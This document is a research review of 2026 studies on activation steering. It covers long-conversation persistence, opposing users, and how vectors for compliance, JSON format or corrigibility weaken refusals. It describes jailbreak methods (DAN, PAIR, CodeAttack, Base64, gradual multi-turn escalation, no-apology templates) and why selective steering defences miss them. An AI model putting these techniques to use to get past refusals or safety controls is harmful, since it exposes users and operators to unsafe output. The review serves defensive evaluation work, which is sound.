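In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) compared steering with a system prompt over 20 turns. They suspected that ordinary steering vectors damage the text because they contain more than the intended concept. If most examples for a concept come from one topic, the difference in means includes that topic, and steering also pushes the model toward it.

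Their method filters the vector:

v = P × (average activation for the concept − average over all concepts)

P keeps only a small set of directions and discards the rest. The method chooses the directions that maximise this quantity:

(spread of the concept's activations) − r × (average spread of the other concepts' activations)

Spread here means the average squared distance from the common centre, and r sets how heavily the method penalises directions that other concepts share. To test the filter, Xenos and colleagues made examples for ten concepts and drew about 90% of the examples from a single topic. Steering scores fell by 46% without the filter and by 12% with it.

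The long-conversation test used Qwen3 8B and five concepts, including islands, textures and terms from drug regulation. Each method was tested in 30 conversations. After the opening request, the user asked a fixed series of follow-up questions that referred back to earlier replies but would fit any subject. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and a reply passed if it scored at least 1 on each. The table compares the average over the first three turns with the average over the last three.

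| Method | Concept present | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered vector | 95% to 98% | 98% to 83% | 93% to 80% |
| System prompt | 91% to 71% | 100% to 100% | 91% to 71% |
| Difference in means | 51% to 50% | 65% to 13% | 36% to 10% |
| Neither | 2% to 2% | 100% to 100% | 2% to 2% |

With the system prompt, the model kept writing well but mentioned the concept less often over time. With either vector, it mentioned the concept as often at the end as at the start, but its writing got worse, and with the difference-in-means vector it fell into repetition loops. The argument from repeated application was therefore right about the effect on content in this test, but it did not account for the damage to the text. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama toward compassion for ten turns, repetition within replies also rose, though the damage was milder.

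With only 30 conversations each, the final scores of 80% and 71% are too close to show a difference between the filtered vector and the system prompt. Xenos and colleagues chose every steering strength by its results on the opening turn. If steering builds up as in the invented example, this procedure picks strengths that are too high for a long conversation, and the difference-in-means vector might have lasted better at a lower strength. It would still have been a poor vector, since nearly two thirds of its replies failed in the first few turns.

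### Ten turns with changing subjects

A vector filtered in this way still adds a fixed push. *DIAL* (2026) instead trains a small network, called an adapter, that reads a written instruction and works out a new edit for every token. From the instruction and the last 16 edited activations, it computes a direction u of length 1 and a minimum position t along it, then applies this formula:

h becomes h + max(0, t − h · u) × u

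This works like the floor in activation capping, except that the direction and the floor change from token to token. The adapter then partly or fully restores the activation's original length. An operator can also set how strongly the adapter applies the instruction.

The long-conversation test combined ten separate requests into one conversation for each concept. The prompted model received the instruction once, in the first user message, while the adapter steered every token. The concept score, again from 0 to 2, developed as follows:

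| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the first message | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Adapter | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |

By the tenth turn, the written instruction had almost no effect on the concept score, which was 0.16 for a model with no instruction. The overall *AxBench* score was 0.75 for the adapter and 0.25 for the prompted model. The adapter's effect lasted longer than the instruction's, but its effect on the concept still fell by more than half, even though it acted on every token. From the second turn on, its scores averaged 0.65 lower than on the same requests asked separately.

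The cause was largely that the adapter had been trained only on single requests. In a second version, half of the training requests followed one to four unrelated exchanges. This version's overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, but training it took about three times the resources. Steering can therefore last through a longer conversation when it is trained for one. Most of the vectors in the safety experiments come only from single requests.

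The comparison put the written instruction at a disadvantage, because a model could reasonably take a request in the first message to apply only to the first question. When every user message repeated the instruction, prompting alone scored 1.34 overall at the tenth turn, nearly as well as the retrained adapter. Prompting and the original adapter together scored 1.47. An operator can therefore remove most of the fading by restating the instruction, which needs no access to activations.

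### Thirty turns in a role

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found a smaller difference between the two methods. They made vectors for six occupations, including a mergers lawyer, a law professor and a cashier, by subtracting activations under the default prompt from activations under a prompt that assigned the role. They then ran 18 conversations of 30 turns for each method on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model rated how well each reply fitted the role on a scale from 0 to 3.

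On Qwen, the steered model's average rating fell from 2.42 over the first five turns to 2.32 over the last five, while the prompted model's fell from 2.37 to 2.19. The steered model's rating declined more slowly by 0.0037 points per turn (95% interval −0.0013 to 0.0087). Over the whole conversation, that adds up to an advantage of about 0.1 points, with an interval from a slight disadvantage to an advantage of about 0.25. This is weak evidence that steering and prompting fade equally fast, because the test was too small to tell and the prompted role faded so little that steering had little room to improve on it.

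In the last five turns, the share of fully successful replies was 13 percentage points higher for the steered Qwen than for the prompted one. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues treat this only as a hint, because they chose those turns after seeing their first results. On Llama, the success rate also fell more slowly with steering than with prompting, but it had less room to fall, since steering succeeded in only 11% of first replies, compared with 44% for prompting.

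Combining steering and the prompt gave Qwen its highest starting rating, 2.62, but also its steepest decline. By the end it scored 2.21, about the same as with the prompt alone. The combination kept its lead in *DIAL*'s test, but there the prompt appeared in every message.

In this study, the researchers normally had the model reread the conversation without steering before each new reply. To test the effect of the cache, they also ran a variant that kept the cache from the earlier steered replies. They could not distinguish the role's rate of decline from that under the normal procedure on either model. This suggests that steered values in the cache did little harm at these strengths, which were mild because the researchers had ruled out any that lowered coherence too far. The collapse that Xenos and colleagues observed may require stronger steering, or it may come mainly from the repeated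 words.

### Why the tests disagree

The results disagree partly because the tests required different behaviors. A model almost never mentions islands unless something makes it, so the score drops as soon as the instruction weakens. A lawyer's manner is harder to distinguish from a normal answer, and most replies to questions outside the role's field received the middle rating of 2 regardless of the method, so fading would barely change the scores.

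The user's messages may also help explain why the written instruction lasted 20 turns in one test and barely two in *DIAL*'s. In the 20-turn test, each question built on the previous answer, so a reply about islands made another one more likely. In *DIAL*'s test, every message changed the subject, so the concept was less likely to carry over. The instruction's position in the system message may also have contributed to the difference.

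*Memory Inception* (2026) also tests a case where the guidance changed partway through the conversation. At 24 turns, difference-in-means steering followed the new guidance better than prompting did, scoring 0.497 against 0.344 on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 1.380 against 0.964 on Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's own method, which inserts the guidance into the KV cache, scored 0.651 on the Qwen3 model and 1.344 on the Llama model. An operator can replace one vector with another, but old instructions and the replies that followed them may remain in the text and compete with the new instructions.

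The user did not try to undo the steering in any of these conversations, so they test only whether a behaviour lasts when nothing opposes it, which is the easier case.

### When the user argues for the opposite value

*Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) tests steering against a user who pushes the other way. It uses two pairs of opposing values from a standard psychological theory: self-direction (choosing one's own path) against security, and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power. All four values are acceptable, so safety training gives the model no obvious reason to reject any of them.

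For each pair of values, the researchers wrote five scenarios, such as a choice between one's own plans and what others expect. A second model played the user for ten turns and pushed toward one of the two values, while the researchers steered the assistant toward the same value or the other one. The assistants were Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. They ran each setting five times.

They compared four ways of steering the assistant. Two were a plain system prompt and a difference-in-means vector. The other two adapted to the conversation. In one, a judge model watched for drift and inserted a reminder, with firmer wording for larger drift. In the other, the strength of the vector depended on the activation:

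strength used = strength × σ(−h · v)

σ is the sigmoid function. If h · v is 2, the activation already points toward the target and the model receives 12% of the full strength. If h · v is −2, it receives 88%.

To measure the result, Liscio and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from an activation how strongly a text expresses each value. After every turn, the model read the conversation again without steering, and they computed:

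alignment = (standardised score for the first value) − (standardised score for the second)

Without steering, all three models leaned toward self-direction and universalism. When the steering promoted one value and the user promoted an opposing one, the value the model already favoured prevailed in 39 of 48 cases. It made little difference whether the steering or the user promoted it.

Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's own bias determines whether the user or the steering prevails. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues suggests a more modest reading. It gives the log-odds of a behaviour as the sum of a starting value, the effect of steering and the effect of the text. If the user's push and the steering are about equally strong, they cancel, and the starting value alone determines the sign. Even a weak bias can therefore determine most outcomes, provided it is larger than the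 difference between the other two effects. On this reading, a persistent enough user or a strong enough vector could reverse the outcome, which fits the nine exceptions.

An average over ten turns can also hide a loss of control. In one condition, a system prompt told Qwen to favour self-direction while the user argued for security. The alignment score was 2.10 after the first turn and between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on, yet the average still counted as a win for the prompt. The opposing user doesn't explain all of this drop, because Qwen's score also fell by 0.87 over a conversation where nobody pushed either way. The first message was the same in every condition and seems to have drawn an unusually strong answer.

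In the hardest condition, the researchers steered the assistant away from the value it preferred while the user argued for that value. The table shows how much the alignment score changed from the first turn to the last. A positive number means the assistant moved toward its preferred value, and so toward the user's position. Coherence is a judge's rating from 0 to 100.

| Model | Steered toward | Drift, system prompt | Drift, vector | Coherence, system prompt | Coherence, vector |
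|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Power | +1.30 | −0.14 | 82 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Power | +1.44 | +0.91 | 93 | 88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Power | +1.53 | +0.35 | 93 | 87 |
| Qwen3 14B | Security | +0.15 | +0.21 | 80 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Security | +1.56 | −0.28 | 93 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Security | +1.35 | +0.50 | 93 | 78 |

The vector's effect lasted better than the prompt's in five of the six rows, which is the best support in these tests for the view that steering outlasts instructions. But in half of the rows the replies were barely usable because the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The researchers had used the smallest strength that clearly changed the alignment score, so they could not have avoided this by turning the vector down.

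Some of the apparent stability may also be a result of the breakdown. A model that repeats the same sentence about security every turn will probably get a steady score from the probe, even though it is no longer responding to the conversation. So the two rows with the clearest collapse can't count as successes for steering. Llama 70B provides better evidence, because the vector reduced drift by more than half and the replies remained mostly coherent.

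The effect of prompts faded even when the user agreed with them. When the system prompt and the user both favoured power, Llama 8B moved toward power for three or four turns, then moved back, and by the seventh turn it favoured universalism again. Its replies stayed fluent, so an operator who would notice endless repetition would have to track the content of the replies to notice this drift.

The adaptive methods helped only partly. Scaling the vector to the activation delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. When the researchers steered the models toward security against the user, scaling raised coherence from 28 to 61 in Llama 8B and from 22 to 35 in Qwen. The written reminders reduced drift in most of the difficult cases without harming fluency.

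Models could collapse whether steering opposed their leaning or matched it. All three models broke down when steered toward security, which they did not favour, but Llama 8B also scored only 23 for coherence when steered toward universalism, which it did favour. Testing one direction therefore doesn't show that the opposite vector is safe to use.

The probe is only moderately accurate; its scores have a rank correlation of about 0.65 with the labels in its training data. Liscio and colleagues trained it on separate texts and did not check its scores on conversations against human judgement. They also used only one model, Gemma 4 31B, to simulate the user, and real users may be more or less persuasive.

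The result matches what Rahman and colleagues saw with programming languages, where vectors worked best toward the model's default. Steering toward refusal should therefore be easier in a model trained to refuse, while reducing flattery may be harder. If a model tends to agree with people, the operator has to steer against both that default and a user who wants agreement. A jailbreak can oppose steering much more strongly than a user who argues for security, so steering toward refusal could still fail in a model trained to refuse.

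### Replies that turn back to the question

The effect of steering can also weaken within a single reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them toward something irrelevant. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while a vector pushed it toward human body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then explained probability. The vector stayed active throughout, and the new explanation still contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

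McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. They counted a reply only if the model openly started again and the new attempt was better. This happened in 3.8% of steered replies from the 70-billion-parameter Llama and in fewer than 1% from the other four models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters. No model restarted in 7,892 replies without steering. They tested only one large model, so its training may matter as much as its size. Vectors made from Wikipedia text instead of learned features gave almost the same rate, 3.6%.

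Reading its own irrelevant text is enough to make the model restart, so it doesn't need to sense the intervention in its activations. In a control experiment, the researchers took the off-topic openings that steering had produced and gave them to the same model without steering, as if it had just written them. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. Its corrections succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about half under steering. The steering vector therefore makes restarts less likely and less successful.

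Relevant text earlier in a reply helps the model resist the vector, and the model's own correction helps more than other relevant text. In another experiment, McKenzie and colleagues scored how relevant the rest of a steered reply was after different earlier text. The score was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after a relevant passage written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own correction, although the passages were the same length and the steering had not changed. The wording of the correction may be more effective, or the act of correcting may engage other parts of the model. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while setting random features to zero did not lower it.

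McKenzie and colleagues tested only steering toward irrelevant subjects, at strengths chosen to spoil most first attempts, and left steering toward or away from harmful content for later work, so these results do not show that large models resist safety steering. An answer about body positions is obviously wrong when the question is about probability, but a refusal is a normal reply to a harmful request and may give the model no reason to start again. A mistaken refusal of a harmless question looks more like an error, and in that case the tendency to start again might even help.

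When the prompt told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, the rate of successful restarts rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. This should still concern a defender, because a user could add such a sentence without knowing anything about the vector. We don't know whether it would weaken steering toward refusal, but it is an easy attack to include in a test.

### Why gradual escalation gets through

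An attacker can also work up to a harmful request in small steps over several turns. Tests with single requests alone would have greatly overstated the protection from steering with O'Brien and colleagues' refusal feature. At the stronger setting, steering cut the share of harmful single requests that the model failed to refuse by about 90%, but it cut the success rate of the multi-turn attack by only about 40%.

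In an escalating attack, no message has to contain the whole harmful request. The attacker asks each time for a little more than the model has already given, so each request looks like a reasonable continuation. By the end, the context contains a series of the model's own cooperative replies, which probably act like the examples in a many-shot prompt. Such text can have a large effect. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, a relevant passage more than tripled the relevance score while the vector stayed the same. That passage helped the model return to a harmless question, but in an escalating attack the same tendency would help the attacker.

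O'Brien and colleagues' feature was always on, so their defence did not have to detect the attack. Selective defences must detect it, which is harder when a conversation escalates gradually. The learned map in *AlphaSteer*, for instance, steers weakly when an activation resembles those of harmless requests, and activations may keep that resemblance until late in a conversation that moves in small steps. A cap on the Assistant Axis could also miss the attack. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on that axis depends mainly on the latest message, and every message in an escalating conversation can sound like an ordinary request to a helpful assistant.

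## Whether steering for one purpose weakens other safeguards

Operators also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as reducing needless refusals or getting output in a fixed format. Several studies from 2026 found that such steering can make a model easier to jailbreak. In the experiments on refusal vectors and activation capping, the steering and the model's safety training both opposed the prompt. Here only the safety training opposes the prompt, and the steering works against that training, so a successful jailbreak is not evidence that prompts can overcome steering.

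An operator who steers a model for safety can strengthen one safeguard and weaken another. Many safety teams want corrigibility, for example, but steering vectors for corrigibility made both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B more likely to fulfil harmful requests.

### General, control and robust specificity

Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, define specificity as the extent to which steering changes only the behaviour it targets. Steering has general specificity if the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities, which the benchmarks in the capping research measured. It has control specificity if closely related behaviours also stay the same. For instance, a model steered to stop refusing harmless questions should still refuse harmful ones. It has robust specificity if those related behaviours stay the same when conditions change, such as under a jailbreak.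 None of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed had tested robust specificity.

They tested all three by steering four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to refuse fewer harmless questions. They compared five methods: difference in means, a vector taken from a classifier, two kinds of trained vector, and projecting out a direction for needless refusals after removing most of its overlap with justified ones. For methods with an adjustable strength, they chose the strength that best separated compliance with harmless requests from compliance with harmful ones. They then sent the models plain harmful requests, and 100 harmful requests with each of 25 jailbreak prompts.

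Before steering, Llama 3.1 8B responded safely to 97% of the plain harmful requests and 55% of the jailbroken ones. On plain requests, only the classifier's vector caused a statistically significant drop (10 points). On jailbroken requests, all five methods lowered the share of safe responses by 19 to 30 points. The next table shows the results for difference in means in all four models. The log-odds columns are calculated from the percentages.

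| Model | Safe on plain requests | Safe on jailbroken requests | Log-odds change, plain | Log-odds change, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% to 93% | 55% to 27% | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95% to 87% | 92% to 77% | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88% to 86% | 60% to 44% | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92% to 96% | 60% to 44% | +0.7 | −0.6 |

In the two Llama models, steering shifted the log-odds by about the same amount with and without a jailbreak, as the formula of Bigelow and colleagues would predict. A fixed shift in log-odds changes a percentage little near 100% and a lot near 50%, so in Llama 3.1 8B the jailbreaks may only have exposed a loss that was hard to see on plain requests. But percentages near 100% are imprecise, and the drop from 97% to 93% could be chance. The results for Qwen and Gemma need another explanation, because steering had a clearly worse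 effect on their jailbroken requests than on their plain ones.

The methods that most reduced needless refusals generally weakened resistance to jailbreaks the most. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the trained vectors weakened it the least, but that vector was also the least useful. It raised compliance by only 4 points on one set of harmless questions and lowered it by 21 on a harder set.

The same pattern appeared in a task without jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé III steered the models to trust a supplied text over their own memory when the two disagreed. Steering made Llama 3.1 8B do so more often, and the model still answered questions about as well as before when given no text. But its accuracy fell from 46% to between 21% and 25% when the text was on a related subject and didn't contain the answer, such as a sentence about the 1996 college basketball champions supplied with a question about 1994.

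### Why the jailbroken requests suffer most

Goyal and Daumé III plotted activations at the last token of each prompt and found that harmful requests behind a jailbreak prompt lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A direction that separates harmless from harmful requests therefore puts many jailbroken requests on the harmless side. According to them, steering that encourages the model to answer harmless requests also encourages it to answer these jailbroken ones.

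A fixed vector shifts every request's activation by the same amount, though. Refusals of jailbroken requests drop more because those requests start closer to the point where the model complies. Suppose the model refuses whenever the first number of an activation is above 2. A plain harmful request is at 4, a harmless question that sounds alarming is at 2.5, and a jailbroken request is at 2.3. Subtracting 1 moves them to 3, 1.5 and 1.3. The model now answers the harmless question, as intended, and still refuses the plain harmful request, but it also answers the jailbroken one. Any shift large enough to make the model answer the harmless question also makes it answer the jailbroken one.

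### Where jailbroken requests lie

Other work suggests that the position of jailbreak prompts in a model's activations depends on the attack. *HARC* (2026) measured separate signals for harmfulness and refusal while models processed three kinds of jailbreak. DAN, a role-play prompt, weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request, reversed the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal remained active. CodeAttack, which hides the request in programming code, weakened both signals, and its requests lay close to harmless ones.

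The position of a prompt's activations also depends on the layer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), the activations of successful jailbreaks resembled those of harmless requests at layer 5 and those of harmful requests by layer 15. The model still complied, so activations that resemble those of harmful requests don't guarantee a refusal.

This is a problem for defences that steer only when a request looks harmful, such as the conditional method of Lee and colleagues. A check based on the harmfulness signal at the end of the prompt could catch DAN but would probably miss PAIR and CodeAttack. Checking the reply instead would help with some attacks, since *HARC* found that both signals returned strongly under DAN and PAIR once the model was writing. But by then the model had started to comply, so the defence would have to interrupt the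 reply.

The learned map in *AlphaSteer* also relies on harmful requests having different activations from harmless ones, yet it blocked over 90% of jailbreaks. This need not contradict Goyal and Daumé III's plots, which show only the two directions along which the activations varied most. The map uses the directions in which harmless activations vary least, and two requests that look alike on the plots can still differ in those directions.

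### Steering for compliance or for JSON

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested vectors that a developer might add to make a model more useful. They made a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each followed by the opening of either a refusal or a helpful answer, and a second vector from 400 requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON. They sent 400 harmful requests to three steered models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also ran an automated attack that rewrote each request based on the steered model's replies, without access to the steering.

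Both vectors made the models less safe even without the rewriting attack. The compliance vector raised the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised it on Llama 2 7B from 0% to 11.5%. Under the attack, the rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 77% to 95% with the compliance vector and to 89% with the JSON vector.

The benefit was sometimes tiny. Llama 3 8B initially refused only 2% of harmless requests. Steering eliminated those refusals but raised the rate of harmful answers by more than 36 percentage points. The benefit was larger for Gemma 7B, whose refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%.

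Steering weakened refusals of plain harmful requests far more in the tests by Xiong and colleagues than in those by Goyal and Daumé III, probably because the two groups chose the steering strength differently. Goyal and Daumé III penalised strengths that increased compliance with harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues did nearly the reverse for their compliance vector. They looked for a strength that kept answers good and refusals of harmful questions low, which favoured the side effect they later reported.

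The JSON result is more informative because a formula set the steering strength using prompts that asked for JSON, and the format has no obvious connection with safety. But Xiong and colleagues compared the steered models only with unsteered ones, not with models told in the prompt to use JSON. Such an instruction might also weaken refusals, so the result doesn't show that steering is riskier than prompting for JSON.

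They trace the effect to the first few tokens of the reply, where steering changed the predicted probabilities most and where a model typically begins either an apology or an answer. Once it has begun an answer, it tends to continue. This could explain how a formatting vector weakens refusals, since a model that opens its reply with JSON has already skipped the usual apology.

Their other explanation is that steering moves harmful requests into the region of harmless ones. On a two-dimensional plot, 61% of harmful requests crossed into that region with the compliance vector and 58% with the JSON vector. This doesn't fit the behaviour of Llama 3 8B well. On another set of harmful requests, its refusal rate fell from 86% to 30% with the compliance vector, but only to 83% with the JSON vector. The absolute figures are uncertain, because the unsteered refusal rate was 25% instead of 86% when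 measured with a different automated judge.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

A vector for an unrelated trait may weaken refusal because it points partly away from the refusal direction. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, using difference-in-means vectors for nine traits in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They sent the models 100 harmful requests, either plain or inside one of two simple jailbreak templates. One required the model to begin with an agreeable sentence, and the other banned apologies and words such as "cannot".

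With plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 points. With the templates, it raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. Steering toward sycophancy generally raised the rate, while steering toward coordination with other AIs lowered it. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect. Subtracting the coordination vector to discourage collusion between AIs could therefore make the model easier to jailbreak.

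The cosine similarity between a vector and the refusal direction predicted these effects well. For the template that demanded an agreeable opening, it accounted for 85 to 91% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest model. Each figure is based on only nine vectors.

When Li and colleagues projected the refusal direction out of each vector before steering, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5 14B with the agreeable-opening template, it fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. They suggest that refusal involves several directions, or that later layers recreate the part they had removed. In either case, overlap with the refusal direction seems to be mostly a sign that a vector is harmful and only partly the cause of the harm.

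A steering vector's similarity to the refusal direction may not reliably indicate whether it will weaken refusal. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering for each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on refusal. Their results may differ from those of Li and colleagues because they tested many more behaviours and used ordinary and borderline requests rather than jailbreaks. Even so, an operator can't treat low similarity as evidence that a vector is safe.

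A more basic limitation of similarity is that it is the same in both directions, while side effects often are not. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Of the tested effects of one behaviour on another, 33 to 50% were significant.

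Ong and colleagues could predict some of these effects without steering the model. They used ordinary text to estimate how a change at the steered layer would affect a later layer, then used simple classifiers to estimate the effect on each behaviour. For the largest predicted side effects, they got the direction right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. A developer could use these predictions to decide which behaviours to test first, but they are wrong too often to replace the tests.

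### Adding harmful requests when making the vector

To preserve safety, Goyal and Daumé III added plain harmful requests, with refusals as the desired answer, to the examples used to make the vector, but this made little difference overall. With difference in means, Llama 3.1 8B's safety under jailbreaks fell by 28 points with or without these examples. They suggest also adding jailbroken requests, but doubt that this would protect against new kinds of attack.

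Xiong and colleagues had more success with a vector made from a mixture of 50 harmless and 50 harmful instructions. On Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate for plain requests was 5% with this mixed vector, 36% with the pure compliance vector and 4% without steering. Under the rewriting attack, the rates were 76% with the mixed vector, 93% with the compliance vector and 73% without steering. This is promising, but the mixed vector may have done very little. The unsteered model refused only 2% of harmless requests, so any reduction in refusals would have been hard to detect.

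Another approach is to adjust a finished vector. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) used 32 harmless and 32 harmful prompts to adjust the vector so that later activations matched those of the steered model on the harmless prompts and those of the unsteered model on the harmful ones. In Qwen2.5 7B, a corrigibility vector had raised the attack success rate from 28.7% to 45%. The adjusted vector brought the rate below 28.7% while keeping the increase in corrigibility. Projecting out the refusal direction did not fully restore safety in this model. However, these tests used only direct harmful requests, so the doubt about new jailbreaks remains.

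Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tested that doubt most directly. They looked for a direction r, of length 1, to remove from the steering vector v:

corrected v = v − (r · v) × r, rescaled to the original length of v

They did not assume that r was the refusal direction. They learned it by minimising:

safety loss + λ₁ × (effect loss − ε₁) + λ₂ × (false-refusal loss − ε₂)

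The safety loss falls as the steered model becomes more likely to begin answers to harmful requests with typical refusal words. The effect loss measures how far the model's output with the corrected vector differs from its output with the original vector on questions about the intended trait. The false-refusal loss rises if the model becomes more likely to refuse harmless requests. The tolerances ε₁ and ε₂ set how much effect loss and false-refusal loss the method allows. During training, each of the weights λ₁ and λ₂ rises when its loss exceeds the tolerance and falls when the loss is within it.

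The harmful training requests were either plain or inside one of three jailbreak templates. The tests added three attacks not used in training: a gradient attack, a search for readable jailbreak prompts, and PAIR. The table shows attack success rates averaged over all seven conditions and three traits (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness).

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
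|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The correction also worked against the attacks missing from the training data. In Qwen2.5 14B at the highest steering strength, the search for readable jailbreaks succeeded 47.7 percentage points more often with the original vector than without steering, but only 1.4 points more often with the corrected one. Across all strengths and attacks, jailbreaks succeeded at most 5 percentage points more often with the corrected vectors than without steering. The corrected vectors' average effect on the trait was 88% to 113% of the original, depending on the model. However, they led to up to 4.2 percentage points more refusals of harmless XSTest questions than the original vectors did.

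These results are evidence that examples of known jailbreaks can protect against new ones. The evidence is weaker if the attackers optimised their text against the unsteered model, because an attacker who optimised against the steered model might find something better. All three added attacks were also at least two years old.

The result may not settle Goyal and Daumé III's doubt for another reason. Li and Kasneci corrected vectors for traits such as self-awareness, which a model can show without answering harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé III steered against needless refusals, where the intended effect is itself greater compliance. This probably makes the wanted effect harder to separate from the unwanted one.

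A second experiment in *OPIUM* hints at this difficulty, although it starts from a vector that increases refusal. In Qwen2.5 7B, that vector lowered the attack success rate from 32.5% to 14.1%, but also made the model fully answer fewer harmless requests. The adjusted vector restored those answers but raised the attack success rate to 27.5%, reversing almost three quarters of the original reduction.

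A correction learned for one vector also only partly reduces the side effects of another. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions they had learned for the three traits in Qwen2.5 7B and removed that average from a sycophancy vector. The vector raised attack success by 10.6 points before the change and by 4.7 points after it.

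## What an evaluation of robust steering should include

Studies of steering against opposing prompts often disagree because they use different baselines and choose the steering strength for different purposes. Some compare the steered model with an unsteered one, and others compare it with a prompted one. Most requirements for a sound evaluation guard against errors that these choices can cause.

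### Crossing the controls with the prompts

A steered model that gives unsafe answers under a jailbreak may still have resisted it far better than an unsteered model would have. A researcher who tests only the steered model can't tell. A crossed design solves this by testing every control condition with every kind of prompt. The control conditions are no control, steering, a prompt defence, and both together. The prompts support the safe behaviour, are neutral, or oppose it. This table gives invented shares of unsafe answers for such a design.

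| Control | Supportive prompt | Neutral prompt | Opposing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% | 80% |
| Steering | 1% | 4% | 40% |
| Prompt defence | 1% | 3% | 50% |
| Both | 1% | 2% | 20% |

In the last column, steering halves the unsafe answers, from 80% to 40%, although it seems to collapse when its own row is read across, from 4% to 40%. Steering cuts the odds of an unsafe answer to a sixth of what they were, and the prompt defence cuts them to a quarter. If the two effects added up in log-odds, the combination would cut the odds to a twenty-fourth and leave 14% of answers unsafe. If it left 20% unsafe, the two would partly duplicate each other. Heyman and Vandeputte found the reverse for formatting instructions in one model, where steering achieved more on top of a written instruction than alone. An evaluation has to test the combination to detect either pattern.

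The supportive column is worth including because it shows whether steering interferes with a prompt that already requests the intended behavior. The refusal vector in the Llama 2 experiment interfered slightly.

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows why an evaluation should also test the unsteered model on the same prompts. The researchers steered models toward a behaviour in multiple-choice questions, then rewrote the questions in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters, digits and symbols. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the average probability of the refusing answer fell from 0.77 to 0.51, which they count as a failure of steering. But 0.51 is about what guessing between two answers gives, and a small model may be unable to read Base64. Their main comparison has no unsteered model on the encoded questions, so it can't show whether the steering failed or the model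 couldn't read the questions.

An evaluation should test the prompt defence both before and after the user's text, in separate runs. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a defence placed after the attack lost more of its effect than one placed before it, but a differently worded attack could reverse this result.

Researchers should also put some effort into wording the defence, because comparing the best of fifty steering settings with one hastily written sentence partly measures the difference in effort. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 control methods, including two kinds of prompt, on two Gemma 2 models. In the smaller model, instructions that a language model had written for each concept raised the concept score by 0.96 out of 2, while a fixed template raised it by 0.77. The template also reduced the relevance of the replies by nearly three times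 as much.

A random vector of the same length is a useful extra control, since any large disturbance might change the answers. Raj included this control. The learned vectors raised the intended scores by 0.124 on average and the random vectors by about 0.001, so the direction mattered in that experiment.

### Equal over-refusal and equal quality

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports over-refusal and a test of general knowledge alongside attack success. Reporting over-refusal lets readers see the trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. But when one method refuses more of everything, readers can't tell which method is better unless the two are compared at the same rate of refusing harmless requests.

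It is practical to measure the prompt defence first, because only steering has an adjustable strength. If the prompt makes the model refuse 8% of harmless requests, the researcher looks for the steering strength that gives the same refusal rate, then compares the harmful answers under the two defences.

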